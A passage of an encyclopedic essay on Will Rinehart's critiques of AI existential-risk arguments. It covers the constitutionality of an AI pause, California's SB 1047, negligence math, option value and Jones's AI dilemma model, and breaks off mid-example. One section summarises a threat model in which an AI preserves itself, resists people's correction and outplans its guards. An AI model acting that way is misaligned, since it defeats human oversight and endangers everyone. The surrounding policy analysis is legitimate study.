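# Will Rinehart's critique of existential-risk arguments in AI policy

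## Rinehart's legal objections to an AI pause and to California's SB 1047, 2024

Will Rinehart is a senior fellow at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank in Washington, where he studies the political economy of technology and innovation. According to the International Center for Law & Economics, in *William Rinehart*, he studied political science at the University of Illinois, earned a master's degree in applied economics at Johns Hopkins, and worked at several policy groups, including TechFreedom and the American Action Forum, before joining AEI. In 2024 he also wrote Techne, a technology newsletter at the online magazine The Dispatch. He argues that lawmakers should base AI policy on demonstrated harms rather than speculation about catastrophe, turn first to existing laws, and account for the drawbacks of precaution.

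In this debate, existential risk, or x-risk, is the risk that advanced AI causes humanity to die out or permanently lose its future prospects. The AI safety community consists of the researchers, writers and campaigners who work to prevent this. Many of them have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, or to the rationalists, an online community with a strong interest in probability and reasoning. They worry most about frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, which laws often identify by the computing power used to train them. Many of their proposals rest on some form of the precautionary principle, the view that a serious possible harm justifies preventive action before anyone has proved the harm. Rinehart disputes this principle, but in the spring of 2024 he began with the narrower question of whether American law would allow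 the safety community's proposals.

### The pause letter

The occasion for Rinehart's objections to a pause was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Laboratories and outside experts were to use that time to write shared safety protocols that would make new systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt." The letter is a clear case of precautionary reasoning because its signatories wanted developers to build powerful systems only once there was good reason to be confident about the effects, with greater confidence required for larger possible effects. The signatories included Elon Musk and two of the best-known researchers in the field, Yoshua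 Bengio and Stuart Russell. Aguirre (2024), in *The Pause Letter*, put the number of signatories after one year at more than 30,000.

On the first anniversary of the open letter calling for an AI pause, Rinehart (2024) asked in *Would It Even Be Constitutional to Pause AI?* what legal framework could support one. He found one sentence in the letter on the subject, a request that governments "step in and institute a moratorium" if the laboratories did not act quickly. The signatories also claimed "ample legal precedent" in a footnote, though they meant precedent for their safety standard, and their example was the OECD's AI Principles, which are not binding. The lack of legal detail proves little on its own, because an open letter is not a draft statute, but Rinehart had better evidence from the discussion that followed. The Effective Altruism Forum's symposium on the pause in September 2023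 did not address how a government would impose one. When he searched that forum and LessWrong, the rationalists' main site, for the leading court cases, he found nothing.

Those cases come from the 1990s, when the federal government treated encryption software as something like a weapon and restricted its export. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, challenged the controls, and the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court recognized software code as a form of speech under the First Amendment. Peter Junger, a law professor who wanted to publish encryption programs on his website, lost in district court but won the same point on appeal in the Sixth Circuit. Rinehart combines these rulings with an argument by John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution, who sees a "good (though untested)" case that a company with a lawfully acquired dataset has a First Amendment right to train a model on it. If so,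 a ban on training would restrict speech. Rinehart adds that the Supreme Court has never decided the question.

Rinehart then considers whether the president could impose a pause without new legislation. The Biden administration had used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute on industrial mobilization, to make developers of the most powerful systems share safety test results with the government. Rinehart finds no clear provision in the Act that would let a president stop a domestic company from building a model. He finds none in the president's emergency powers either, and notes that the Berman Amendments, which shield informational materials from emergency sanctions, would make it hard to shut down software and communication services. Congress would probably have to pass a new law to impose a pause.

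The First Amendment is a much more serious obstacle than the gap in the president's powers, because Congress can fix that gap by passing a statute but cannot fix a First Amendment violation that way. The argument therefore depends mainly on how broadly Bernstein and Junger apply.

Eighteen months later, Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, provided the kind of analysis Rinehart had looked for and not found. They agree with him that a standing system of restrictions needs new legislation from Congress, but say emergency powers might let the government restrict dangerous AI in a true emergency, where Rinehart had found no clear provision. Unlike Rinehart, they apply the Ninth Circuit's distinction between source code and object code to the parts of an AI model. The court protected Bernstein's source code because people read, taught and discussed it, but declined to protect object code,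 which only instructs a machine. Engineers write the algorithms for training and running a model in a readable language and use them to exchange ideas, so the First Amendment likely covers those algorithms. Training produces the model's weights, up to trillions of numbers that determine its behavior. Mark and Scher liken these to object code and think the First Amendment likely does not protect them, because nobody discusses individual weights and they convey no ideas between people.

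They also dispute the strength of the precedents. Bernstein is not binding, and they read it as covering software that an academic used in a speech-like way, not as a general rule that software is speech. In Junger, the judges called source code expressive but added that courts should consider its functional capabilities when weighing the government's interest in regulating it. Rinehart quotes only the first half of that holding.

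A government's options then depend on the form of the restriction. A scheme to classify AI research, as the Atomic Energy Act does for nuclear research, would be a classic prior restraint, meaning a ban on speech before it happens. Courts presume such bans unconstitutional unless the speech poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Mark and Scher think a licensing system for both training and releasing models would likely survive as an administrative prior restraint if it had proper procedural safeguards. A flat moratorium would restrict similar activities but lack the licensing system's procedures, so their argument only partly applies to the 2023 proposal.

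There are reasons to treat this reply with caution. Both men want government to restrict dangerous AI, and Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organizations concerned with AI catastrophe. The institute's page for the project, *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025), describes it as mentored work outside the supervising team's expertise and as a "starting point for future work." Mark and Scher also acknowledge the counterargument that the functional and expressive parts of a language model may be impossible to separate. Still, they show that "code is speech" does not settle the matter. Rinehart's claim that a pause would probably need an act of Congress stands, except in a true emergency. He also suggests that the Constitution might forbid even such an act, but that is an open question and he has given only one side of it.

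### SB 1047

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a California bill to impose safety duties on developers of frontier models. Rinehart criticized it in May in *A New Proposed AI Regulation in California* (2024), and again in September, after the legislature had passed it. The second article appeared in his newsletter as *California's High-Stakes AI Bill Lacks Legal Awareness* and on AEI's site as *California's SB 1047 Moves Closer to Changing the AI Landscape* (2024).

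The bill identified its targets by computing power. It applied to models whose training took more than 10^26 operations, the single additions and multiplications that a computer performs. By the estimates Rinehart cites, GPT-4 took about a fifth of that and Google's Gemini Ultra about half, so the bill would have missed every model then on the market and caught the next generation. Between his two articles the legislature changed a good deal, some of it in the direction he wanted:

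| | Bill in May 2024 | Bill as passed |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations, or similar performance on common benchmarks | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in training cost |
| Training | No training while an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained | Safety measures in place before training; reasonable care throughout |
| Oversight | A new Frontier Model Division, whose guidance developers had to implement | A nine-member board, whose guidance developers had to consider |
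| Fines of 10%, later 30%, of training cost | For violations as such | Only after actual harm or an imminent threat |
| Sellers of computing power | Identify large customers and publish uniform prices | Identify large customers |

Rinehart's main worry about the bill's coverage had been the benchmark clause. Small models improve quickly, and he expected that cheap ones would match the previous year's largest models and fall under the law one after another. The $100 million floor removed that problem.

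AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an archived copy of the final text, sets out the duties the bill would have imposed on developers. Before training a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, be able to shut down every copy under its control, and adopt a written safety protocol with a testing procedure. Before release, the developer would have had to test whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm," and hold it back if the risk was unreasonable. Critical harm meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure; the same scale of harm from a model that acted with little human oversight in ways that would be criminal for a person; or comparably grave harm. Harm from information that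 an ordinary person could find elsewhere did not count. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year.

Rinehart mainly objects that the framework assumes advanced models will pose a threat, "an assumption that remains highly contested," and prescribes safety protocols that experts have not agreed on. In May he quoted the policy writer Dean Ball, who called the bill's scenarios "the stuff of science fiction, codified in law." Rinehart concluded from a decade of technology regulation that rules impose serious costs and that legislators should therefore match them to "clearly established harms."

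The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had answered this in August in his *Guide to SB 1047*. He explains that the computing threshold only determines which developers must test their models for dangerous capabilities. A developer whose tests find none records the result and goes ahead. On that reading, the legislature only had to believe that models of this size were worth checking, not that any given model was dangerous. He also denies that the harms are imaginary, since a faulty software update from the security firm CrowdStrike had apparently just caused more than $500 million in damage, with no AI involved. The example shows that losses of that size happen, but not that AI models make them more likely, which was the point in dispute. Mowshowitz more or less concedes that this dispute matters, since he lists disbelief in catastrophic harm from future models as the best reason to oppose the bill.

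Rinehart adds that if the models are as dangerous as some people claim, "California shouldn't be regulating them anyway," because such a danger is the federal government's responsibility. The point has force, since weapons of mass destruction are hardly a state matter. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #78* that Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, made the same complaint. He replies that he would also prefer a federal law, but that Congress was not about to pass one, and that a federal law would supersede California's if it came. Rinehart preferred one federal step to SB 1047: the agreements that gave the U.S. AI Safety Institute early access to new models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Those agreements covered only the two companies, however. Congress had passed no law comparable to SB 1047, so leaving the matter to the federal government meant that developers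 would, for the time being, have no duty to publish safety plans or submit to outside audits, both of which SB 1047 required.

Rinehart's strongest specific legal objection is to the rule that sellers of large amounts of computing power collect their customers' identities, payment details and internet addresses. Kevin Bankston, a specialist in technology law, thought this appeared to violate the federal Stored Communications Act, and Rinehart notes that the government generally needs a subpoena or court order for such information. The legislature kept the rule even though Anthropic had asked for its removal. Rinehart is less persuasive when he writes that a mandatory "killswitch" inherently involves the First Amendment. He relies on Villasenor, but the argument he quotes is about a right to train on lawful data. Requiring developers to be able to switch off their own copies of a finished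 model does not restrict that right, and according to Mark and Scher, the weights are the least protected part of the system.

### The negligence calculation

Most of the bill's duties turned on the word "reasonable," which Rinehart calls notoriously tricky to define in law. To show where it might lead, he quotes a commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten who applied the Hand formula, a test for negligence named after the judge Learned Hand. A person is negligent if he omits a precaution whose burden B is smaller than the probability P of the accident it would prevent, multiplied by the loss L:

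B < P × L

If the loss is the destruction of everything of value, the commenter reasons, the right-hand side is infinite and a developer must take every precaution in its power. Suppose instead that the loss is $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, and that p(doom), a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes such a catastrophe, is 10%. Then

0.10 × $100 trillion = $10 trillion,

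and any precaution up to that price is obligatory. Rinehart agrees that this is absurd and says it is what happens when people try to mandate such ideas.

The arithmetic is correct for one kind of precaution only, the kind that removes the whole risk. P in the formula is the probability of the accident that the precaution would prevent, and a round of testing or a better lock on the weights prevents some accidents and not others. The right figure is the reduction in probability that the precaution buys. One that takes the risk from 10% to 9.99%, a cut of 0.01 percentage points, justifies

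0.0001 × $100 trillion = $10 billion.

The $10 billion figure is a thousandth of the commenter's, and at that level a developer is no longer obliged to take every precaution within reach. But it is also a hundred times the training cost at which SB 1047 began to apply, so part of Rinehart's worry remains. The result depends almost entirely on the reduction in risk, which nobody knows how to measure. A developer who estimated that reduction at one in a million would have to spend up to $100 million, but only up to $100,000 if the estimate were one in a billion. Two honest engineers could easily differ by that much. If the loss really is infinite, the correction does not help, because any fraction of infinity is still infinite.

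The commenter granted that no court would hear the extreme case, since nobody would be left to sue, and that real suits would concern smaller disasters. The formula gives sensible results for those. For an attack that causes $500 million in damage, the bill's minimum, a precaution that lowers the chance of the attack by one percentage point is worth up to $5 million.

Under the final bill, courts would have had to consider more than the Hand formula, including the quality of the developer's safety protocol, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with those of developers of similar models. Mowshowitz stresses that reasonable care balances costs against benefits, unlike the rule for nuclear power, which he says does no such balancing and requires as much safety as can reasonably be achieved. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) adds that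 reasonable care has centuries of precedent behind it and already binds AI developers through ordinary tort law. If the Hand formula gives absurd answers for frontier models under SB 1047, as Rinehart argues, it gives the same answers under the existing negligence law that he would later ask policymakers to rely on.

### The quarrel with Alexander and Mowshowitz

Rinehart also criticized the bill's best-known online defenders, Mowshowitz and Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who writes Astral Codex Ten. He says he thinks highly of both and has learned from them, but he finds their analysis "grounded in rationalism rather than legality" and naive about legal process and history.

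An early version of SB 1047 required sellers of computing power to publish uniform prices and banned "unlawful discrimination" in access. Mowshowitz had asked what a law achieves by forbidding things that are already illegal. Rinehart, who knew the long fights over what telephone companies could charge rivals to use their networks, correctly recognized the section as rate regulation. By August, Mowshowitz was writing about it under the heading of price controls, and he welcomed its removal.

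The example from Alexander holds up less well. Rinehart quotes him as writing that the same bill could turn out excellent or terrible depending on whether well-intentioned people or idiots interpret it. Rinehart objects that well-intentioned agencies also stretch their powers, as the Food and Drug Administration did when it tried to regulate tobacco under its authority over drugs and devices. In the original, Astral Codex Ten's *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill*, the remark closes a list of what Alexander considers reasonable objections to the bill. There he worries about courts reinterpreting a statute well beyond its intended meaning, and about the guidance a state department would issue on testing. Rinehart's ellipsis drops the sentences about the guidance, and he stops before Alexander's modest answer that the bill seemed better written than most, and clearer than the rules in medicine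 or aerospace. Alexander had considered the danger and judged it tolerable, though one can disagree with that judgment.

In favor of the bill, both men argued that it required little of developers. Alexander pointed out that every large developer except Meta already ran the kind of tests it required, guessed that testing would add less than 1% to the cost of a new model, and noted that companies could still release their models openly, because the shutdown requirement covered only copies in their own possession. Mowshowitz saw transparency as the main gain. Developers would have to publish their safety plans and test results, outsiders could find flaws in them, and employees who reported problems would be protected from retaliation. He also argued that legislators who wait for a disaster will write a much harsher law in the week after it.

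### The veto

SB 1047 passed the Assembly 49 to 15 and the Senate 29 to 9. Crowell & Moring's *Gov. Newsom Vetoes AI Bill but Leaves the Door Open* (2024) lists Musk, Anthropic and the Los Angeles Times editorial board among the bill's supporters, and Meta, OpenAI and Nancy Pelosi among its opponents. According to Astral Codex Ten, Californians favored the bill by 62% to 25% in a poll whose wording both sides had agreed on.

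Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller specialized ones might prove just as dangerous, and so could give the public "a false sense of security." He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, whether or not anyone used the system in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading. Alexander did not believe Newsom's first reason. He doubted that anyone opposed the bill for leaving small models alone and, writing partly from anonymous sources among its backers, suspected the influence of wealthy technology donors.

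Newsom's demand for evidence is close to Rinehart's, and Newsom mentioned with approval more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" that he had signed in the previous thirty days. But he did not mention the First Amendment or the Stored Communications Act, and no court ever considered whether the bill violated either. He also disagreed with those who saw no problem to solve, or no role for California in solving it, and he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

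## Rinehart's August 2024 essay on existential risk and precaution

Rinehart's two articles on SB 1047 dealt mainly with what a legislature may lawfully do. Between them, in August 2024, he published *The Four Fault Lines in AI Policy* (Rinehart, 2024), about the reasons people gave for wanting such laws. He reports on about a dozen meetings over the previous year with people in or near the AI safety community. He describes them as a new interest group in Washington, connected to the technology industry, concerned only with AI and mostly new to policy.

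Rinehart sees four divisions in the debate over AI. The first is between Washington, where people discuss regulatory scope, legislation and lawsuits, and San Francisco, where people in the technology industry discuss safety, risk and alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. The second is over when AI will match or exceed human abilities and how likely a catastrophe is. The third concerns how existential risk is constructed, roughly the assumptions that lead from rapid progress to doom. The fourth concerns the wish to "get ahead of it," a phrase Rinehart heard from Senator Amy Klobuchar in a talk on deepfakes and, he says, repeatedly in his meetings.

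Rinehart had a dozen conversations with people trying to influence AI policy. Existential risk was the main motive of nearly everyone he met, and only one person knew of the First Amendment objection to AI regulation, having read about it in Rinehart's own work. The conversations are enough to establish that some people hold these views, but not how common the views are in the wider safety community. Rinehart does not explain how the meetings came about and gives no count on most questions, and people who discuss policy with a think-tank researcher may differ from those who do the technical work. The fact that the people he met didn't know the law is also not evidence about whether the danger they fear is real.

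### From fast progress to doom

Most of the conversations began with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as a person at most kinds of intellectual work. Rinehart cites a forecast from Metaculus, a site that pools its users' predictions, which in August 2024 was that AGI would arrive on May 24, 2033. He writes that most of his contacts thought such forecasts underestimated how long AGI would take. Taken literally, this means they expected it after 2033, though he may have meant that they expected it sooner.

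Superintelligence is a level of ability beyond AGI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in 1997 as intelligence "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field." Eliezer Yudkowsky, an influential early writer on AI catastrophe, described a "hard takeoff," or "FOOM," in which an AI repeatedly uses its new abilities to improve itself further and soon far surpasses humans. In a soft takeoff, the same process takes years. Rinehart adds that superintelligence may be impossible.

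Rinehart's contacts seemed to assume that a faster passage from AGI to superintelligence necessarily means a high risk of doom, which he doubts. He is right that speed alone does not make a system dangerous, but the usual argument has other premises. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set it out in five steps in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. People find it hard to specify exactly what they want an AI to do. Whatever goal the AI ends up with, it will probably try to preserve itself and gather resources, because these help with almost any goal. It may improve itself rapidly. When people notice that its goal is wrong and try to correct it, the AI has reason to resist. By then it may be too capable for them to succeed.

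A faster takeoff would leave people less time to find and fix a fault, so speed affects the risk, but only if the argument's other premises hold. Rinehart does not say which of those premises he rejects.

Swoboda and colleagues also examine the popular reply that humanity will have several chances to stop. It can decline to build a superintelligence, keep control of the energy and chips the system needs, keep it away from weapons, or switch it off. They find the later checkpoints unconvincing because a superintelligence could manipulate or outplan whoever guarded them. This objection depends heavily on defining superintelligence as a system that surpasses people at everything. Such a system would outwit its guards, but whether developers will ever build one is part of the dispute. The objection is stronger for the first checkpoint, where developers would have to recognize that a model was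 dangerous and then all agree to hold back. No leading laboratory joined the pause that the Future of Life Institute, Uuk's employer, had asked for in 2023.

Swoboda and colleagues consider two more arguments, neither of which Rinehart makes in the essay. One is that talk of extinction distracts governments from present harms, which would support his preference for acting on demonstrated harms. They find little evidence for this, and cite the bills Newsom signed on current problems as evidence against it. The other is that ordinary recklessness and malice cause most AI dangers, so it is enough to guard against those. They agree that doing so would prevent many harms, but reply that one may have to study the extreme scenarios to learn which human failings matter most.

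### Radical agnosticism

Rinehart adopts the position of the economist Tyler Cowen, from Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), instead of disputing the premises. Cowen argues that nobody can predict the long-run effects of a radical technology. No one at the beginning of the printing press or the fossil fuel era had much idea of what would follow. He therefore declines to argue with predictions of doom on their own terms and recommends "radical agnosticism," the view that every specific scenario, including extinction, is unlikely. He also argues that it is easier to describe how everything might collapse than how a society might adjust, so people become more pessimistic the longer they reason about an unknown future.

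Rinehart's first quotation from Marginal Revolution ends just before Cowen says that he still favors constructive work on alignment and has funded some of it. Cowen's agnosticism therefore doesn't rule out spending money on the problem.

Scott Alexander answered in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to reason that because nobody has any idea how something will go, it will be fine. Alexander looks for a premise that might connect the two and tries three:

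- Things that kill all of humanity are very rare, so one should assume a low risk until someone shows otherwise. Alexander replies that the base rate depends on the comparison. Of perhaps a hundred major inventions since agriculture, none has killed everyone. But by his count a more intelligent species has succeeded an earlier human ancestor about a dozen times, and each time the predecessor died out.
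- Extinction is one of a hundred possible outcomes, so its probability is about 1%. Alexander imagines a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. People could think of dozens of harmless reasons for its visit, and an attack would be no less likely for that.
- A danger that nobody has proved counts as zero. Alexander says doctors made this mistake early in the coronavirus outbreak, when they took a lack of studies on human-to-human spread as a reason to relax.

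Alexander is right that ignorance does not make a danger improbable, but it does not make it probable either. His rule of assigning 50% under total uncertainty has a fault much like the one he finds in the second premise. Someone totally uncertain whether AI will kill everyone, enslave everyone or make everyone better off would have to give each outcome 50%, for a total of 150%. He says any figure other than 50% must rest on specific arguments about AI, so his own estimate of a 33% chance of extinction must as well.

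He also skips Cowen's reasons, given in the Marginal Revolution post, for going ahead. Cowen thinks that the long calm most Americans have known is ending anyway, that AI promises immense benefits, that China might take the lead if America waited, and that no international agreement is within reach. This is a much better argument than "it will be fine." But each of these claims is a forecast, and if nobody can foresee the effects of a radical technology, predictions of immense benefits are as doubtful as predictions of doom.

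Agnosticism may favor some action. The Effective Altruism Forum post *x risk agnosticism* argues that society should spend something on studying and reducing catastrophic risks unless it can rule them out with extreme confidence, perhaps by putting their probability below one in a million. Rinehart could accept this, since he mostly objects to restrictions, which cost far more than research.

Rinehart's remaining objection is to p(doom) itself. He quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa: "A probability estimate is meaningless if the event is not well defined." The complaint is fair, since someone who gives extinction a 5% chance and permanent dictatorship another 10% could honestly report a p(doom) of either 5% or 15%. Swoboda and colleagues find the same vagueness among writers who warn of catastrophe, such as Yoshua Bengio, and among critics, such as Joy Buolamwini.

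Several definitions would solve this problem. Swoboda and colleagues propose defining doom as human extinction. According to the newsletter Faster, Please!, the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner also define p(doom) as the probability of extinction after superintelligent AI arrives. Rinehart describes existential risk as the worry that an AI agent goes rogue and causes something like extinction or permanent global totalitarianism. His description leaves out people using AI to make a weapon such as a new pathogen, which is one of the two main routes to extinction that Swoboda and colleagues discuss. Defining the event makes an estimate meaningful but does not show whether the probability is high or low.

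### Precaution and the value of waiting

Rinehart treats the wish to get ahead of AI as a case of the precautionary principle, which has quite different versions. The Rio Declaration of 1992 states that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Stricter versions put the burden of proof on whoever wants to proceed, and the strictest forbid an activity without scientific proof that it will do no harm. Klobuchar's example of deepfakes hardly depends on any version of the principle, because they already existed when she spoke.

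Rinehart credits Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, with formalizing the principle. They had a narrower problem: whether to develop a piece of wild land when nobody can undo the development and nobody yet knows what the land will be worth if left alone. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the model in two periods. Let B₁ be the benefit in the present and B₂ the benefit in the future. The number 1 stands for developed land, 0 for preserved land, and θ for whatever is still unknown. Developing now has an expected value of

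V(1) = B₁(1) + E[B₂(1, θ)],

because the land stays developed. Preserving it for now has an expected value of

V(0) = B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}],

because the owner will learn θ before choosing again and can then take the better option. An analyst who ignores this learning would compare the two average benefits today and pick the higher. But the average of the best outcomes is never lower than the best of the averages, so that analyst tends to undervalue preservation. The difference is the option value.

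Suppose developed land will be worth 60, and wild land will be worth either 100 or nothing, with equal probability. Wild land is worth 50 on average, so an analyst who ignores learning would develop. An owner who waits to learn what wild land will be worth gets 100 half the time and 60 the other half, an average of 80, so the option value is 80 − 60 = 20. But if developing immediately also brought 25 that the owner would lose by waiting, it would be worth 85 and would be the better choice.

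Arrow and Fisher's model therefore already includes the cost of waiting. Rinehart mistakenly credits Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck with adding that cost in 1994 as a "significant caveat." They instead used the theory of financial options to extend the case for waiting to business investment. In their basic model, as Fisher describes it, a firm can sink money into a factory now, or wait a period and see whether the price of its product rises or falls. If it waits, it loses early sales but may avoid a bad investment. An irreversible investment can therefore be worth postponing even when it would be profitable on average.

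Rinehart's reading still has some support. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, shows that the two models' option values measure different things, although Fisher calls the models formally equivalent. Arrow and Fisher's is the value of learning to someone who has decided to wait, while Dixit and Pindyck's is the net gain from waiting, after subtracting the returns given up. If developing the land brought an immediate return of 5, Arrow and Fisher's measure would still be 20, but Dixit and Pindyck's would be 15. With an immediate return of 25, Dixit and Pindyck's would be zero. Their measure makes the lost returns easier to see, but either measure leads to the same decision when used correctly.

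Rinehart also says that the precautionary principle rests on risk neutrality, and he would like society to be more tolerant of risk. A risk-neutral person compares only averages, and so values 50 for certain the same as an even chance of 100 or nothing. Fisher points out that the option value does not depend on risk aversion, and the landowner in the example above compared only averages. The reason to wait comes from what the owner will learn, so greater tolerance of risk does not by itself remove that reason.

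Applying the model to AI requires identifying which step is irreversible and what people could learn by waiting. A company that publishes an AI model's weights cannot recall them, but it can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers. Researchers would learn little from a pause if they can learn about dangerous systems only by building them. The OECD notes that the costs of a policy can also be irreversible, and Rinehart later used option value, in 2025, as a reason to delay regulation.

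His better argument is that delay sacrifices large benefits, but another of his views weakens it. Rinehart thinks most people overestimate how easily companies will adopt AI, and cites a 2024 Upwork survey in which 77% of workers using AI said it had lowered their productivity and added to their workload in at least one way. If the benefits arrive slowly for such reasons, a few months' delay in building the next model sacrifices less than it would if companies could use the model at once.

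Precaution and support for innovation are compatible as long as neither side treats its own concern as beyond price. A regulator can make two mistakes, restricting a harmless technology or permitting a harmful one. If p is the probability of harm, M the cost of missing a real danger and F the cost of a needless restriction, then restriction is the better bet when

p × M > (1 − p) × F.

If missing the danger (M) would do 99 times as much harm as restricting needlessly (F), the regulator should act on any probability (p) above 1%. If the two mistakes would do equal harm, it should act only above 50%. The threshold also depends on the measure, because F is small for a testing requirement and very large for a ban on training, so the same evidence can justify one and not the other. Regulators can sometimes avoid the choice by allowing a limited trial, which keeps M small while they learn more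 about p. This works best for a particular product, because a general-purpose model has too many possible uses for anyone to estimate the harms in advance.

### Longer lives against the risk of extinction

Rinehart's boldest claim is that if advanced AI reduces mortality, "we should be willing to bear even large existential risks." He names no source, but he probably had in mind *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), in which the Stanford economist Charles Jones finds that lower mortality from AI "can make large existential risks bearable."

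Jones imagines a planner who maximizes the total well-being of everyone over time, with some discount for the future. Without AI, consumption per person grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which implies a life expectancy of 100. With AI, consumption grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite at once, and mortality may fall by half, which doubles life expectancy to 200. In exchange, the planner accepts a single chance, δ, that everyone dies immediately. AI is worth using if δ is below the cutoff

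δ* = 1 − U(without AI) / U(with AI),

where U is total well-being. The result depends heavily on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is close to 1, each doubling of consumption adds about the same amount of well-being. When γ is 2 or more, well-being approaches a ceiling that no amount of wealth can exceed. Jones sets the value of a year of life today at about six times a year's consumption. The cutoffs are then:

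| γ | 10% growth, same mortality | 10% growth, half the mortality | Infinite consumption, same mortality | Infinite consumption, half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Rinehart's claim follows from the model. Jones explains that a lower death rate and a risk of extinction are "in the same units," since both change a person's chance of dying, whereas extra consumption matters less and less as people grow rich. But Rinehart also says he cares a lot about growth, and the model gives growth much less weight. With γ at 2, infinite consumption justifies a risk of only about 7%, while by the same formula halving mortality with no extra growth would justify about 26%. Rinehart's claim also requires enormous medical gains. If AI cut mortality by a tenth instead of half, the cutoff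 with 10% growth would be about 10%.

Using any of these cutoffs requires an estimate of the risk, which Rinehart's agnosticism rules out. A simpler model in the same paper shows how much the estimate matters. In that model, AI brings 10% growth and a constant yearly risk of extinction, and γ is 1. If the yearly risk is 1%, the best choice is to run the AI for 40 years, which multiplies consumption by 55 and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. At 2%, the best choice is not to run it at all. Jones says he made up both risk figures, and someone who thinks nobody can foresee AI's effects has no way to choose between them.

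Jones's planner also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones notes that many people consider the first worse, which would lower the cutoffs. Giving the future more weight can raise or lower the cutoffs. With infinite consumption and γ at 2, a lower discount rate reduces the cutoff from 7.1% to 3.1% if mortality stays the same, because more is at stake. If mortality halves, it raises the cutoff from 30.4% to 91.2%, because future generations would live longer too.

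The model's most important omission for policy is the option to delay, since the planner must choose between AI now and no AI ever. Jones acknowledges that safety research might lower the risk and that waiting for it might then be best. *‘The AI Dilemma’*, a post that extends his model for effective altruists, includes the option of a pause, and since a correction in August 2025 its results include cases in which a pause is optimal. In Jones's own formula, with γ at 2, 10% growth, mortality halved and a 20% risk of extinction, using AI now beats never using it, because the risk is well below the 29% cutoff. Yet a ten-year delay would be better still if it reduced the risk to below about 17%, even after counting the growth and longer lives that people would miss in the meantime.

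## The case for waiting and for using existing law, 2025

In August 2024, Rinehart complained that advocates of precaution leave out the downsides of delay. Six months later, in two articles published on consecutive days, he himself argued for delay in lawmaking. In *The Best AI Law May Be One That Already Exists* (2025), he asks state legislators to rely on laws that already apply to AI though they were not written for it, such as consumer protection, anti-discrimination, product liability and negligence law. *The Value of Waiting* (2025) focuses on the economic argument for holding back.

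The number of state AI bills alarmed Rinehart, who cites a count of 636 in 2024 and another 444 before the end of January 2025. Goodwin's *Federal AI Moratorium Out, State AI Regulation Gold Rush In* (2025), a law firm's overview, counts nearly 700 bills in 2024, of which about 20%, or roughly 140, became law.

Rinehart chose two bills as likely models for other states. The Texas Responsible AI Governance Act (TRAIGA) would originally have required companies to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, banned some uses of AI and set up a council to write binding rules on AI ethics. Texas enacted the bill in June 2025, but only after legislators had pared back the duties on private companies to focus on intentional acts (Davis Polk, *Texas governor signs Responsible AI Governance Act*, 2025). Virginia's House Bill 2094 would have required safeguards against discrimination in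 AI systems that companies use for consequential decisions about jobs, loans, health care, housing and insurance (Levi and Ridgway, *Veto of Virginia AI Bill Raises Questions About the Future*, 2025). Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it in March 2025, partly because many existing laws already covered discriminatory practices, privacy and libel.

### Regulation as an option

Both articles start from the "pacing problem," the observation that technology changes faster than law. Rinehart sees this as a reason to wait, though people usually conclude that legislators should hurry. He draws on the finance concept of a real option, which is a company's right, but not its obligation, to make an investment later. For example, a mining company with a lease on a copper deposit can wait to see whether the price of copper rises before it pays for a mine. The lease is worth something even if the company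 never digs.

Rinehart argues that a legislature has a similar option: it can pass a law now or act later with better information. He writes that a new regulation's total value includes the value of preserving future flexibility. Strictly, that flexibility is a benefit of waiting, so an analyst should subtract it from the value of acting now, but this correction does not weaken his argument. In *The Value of Waiting in Lawmaking* (2001), Parisi, Fon and Ghei had already compared lawmaking to investment, arguing that a legislature cannot recover the cost of making a law that turns out badly. Arrow and Fisher had used the same reasoning to defend leaving wild land undeveloped.

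An illustration with invented numbers shows when the argument works. Suppose a rule costs 10 and would prevent a harm of 30 if a certain danger is real, which has a probability of one half. Compared with never having the rule, passing it now yields on average

½ × 30 − 10 = 5.

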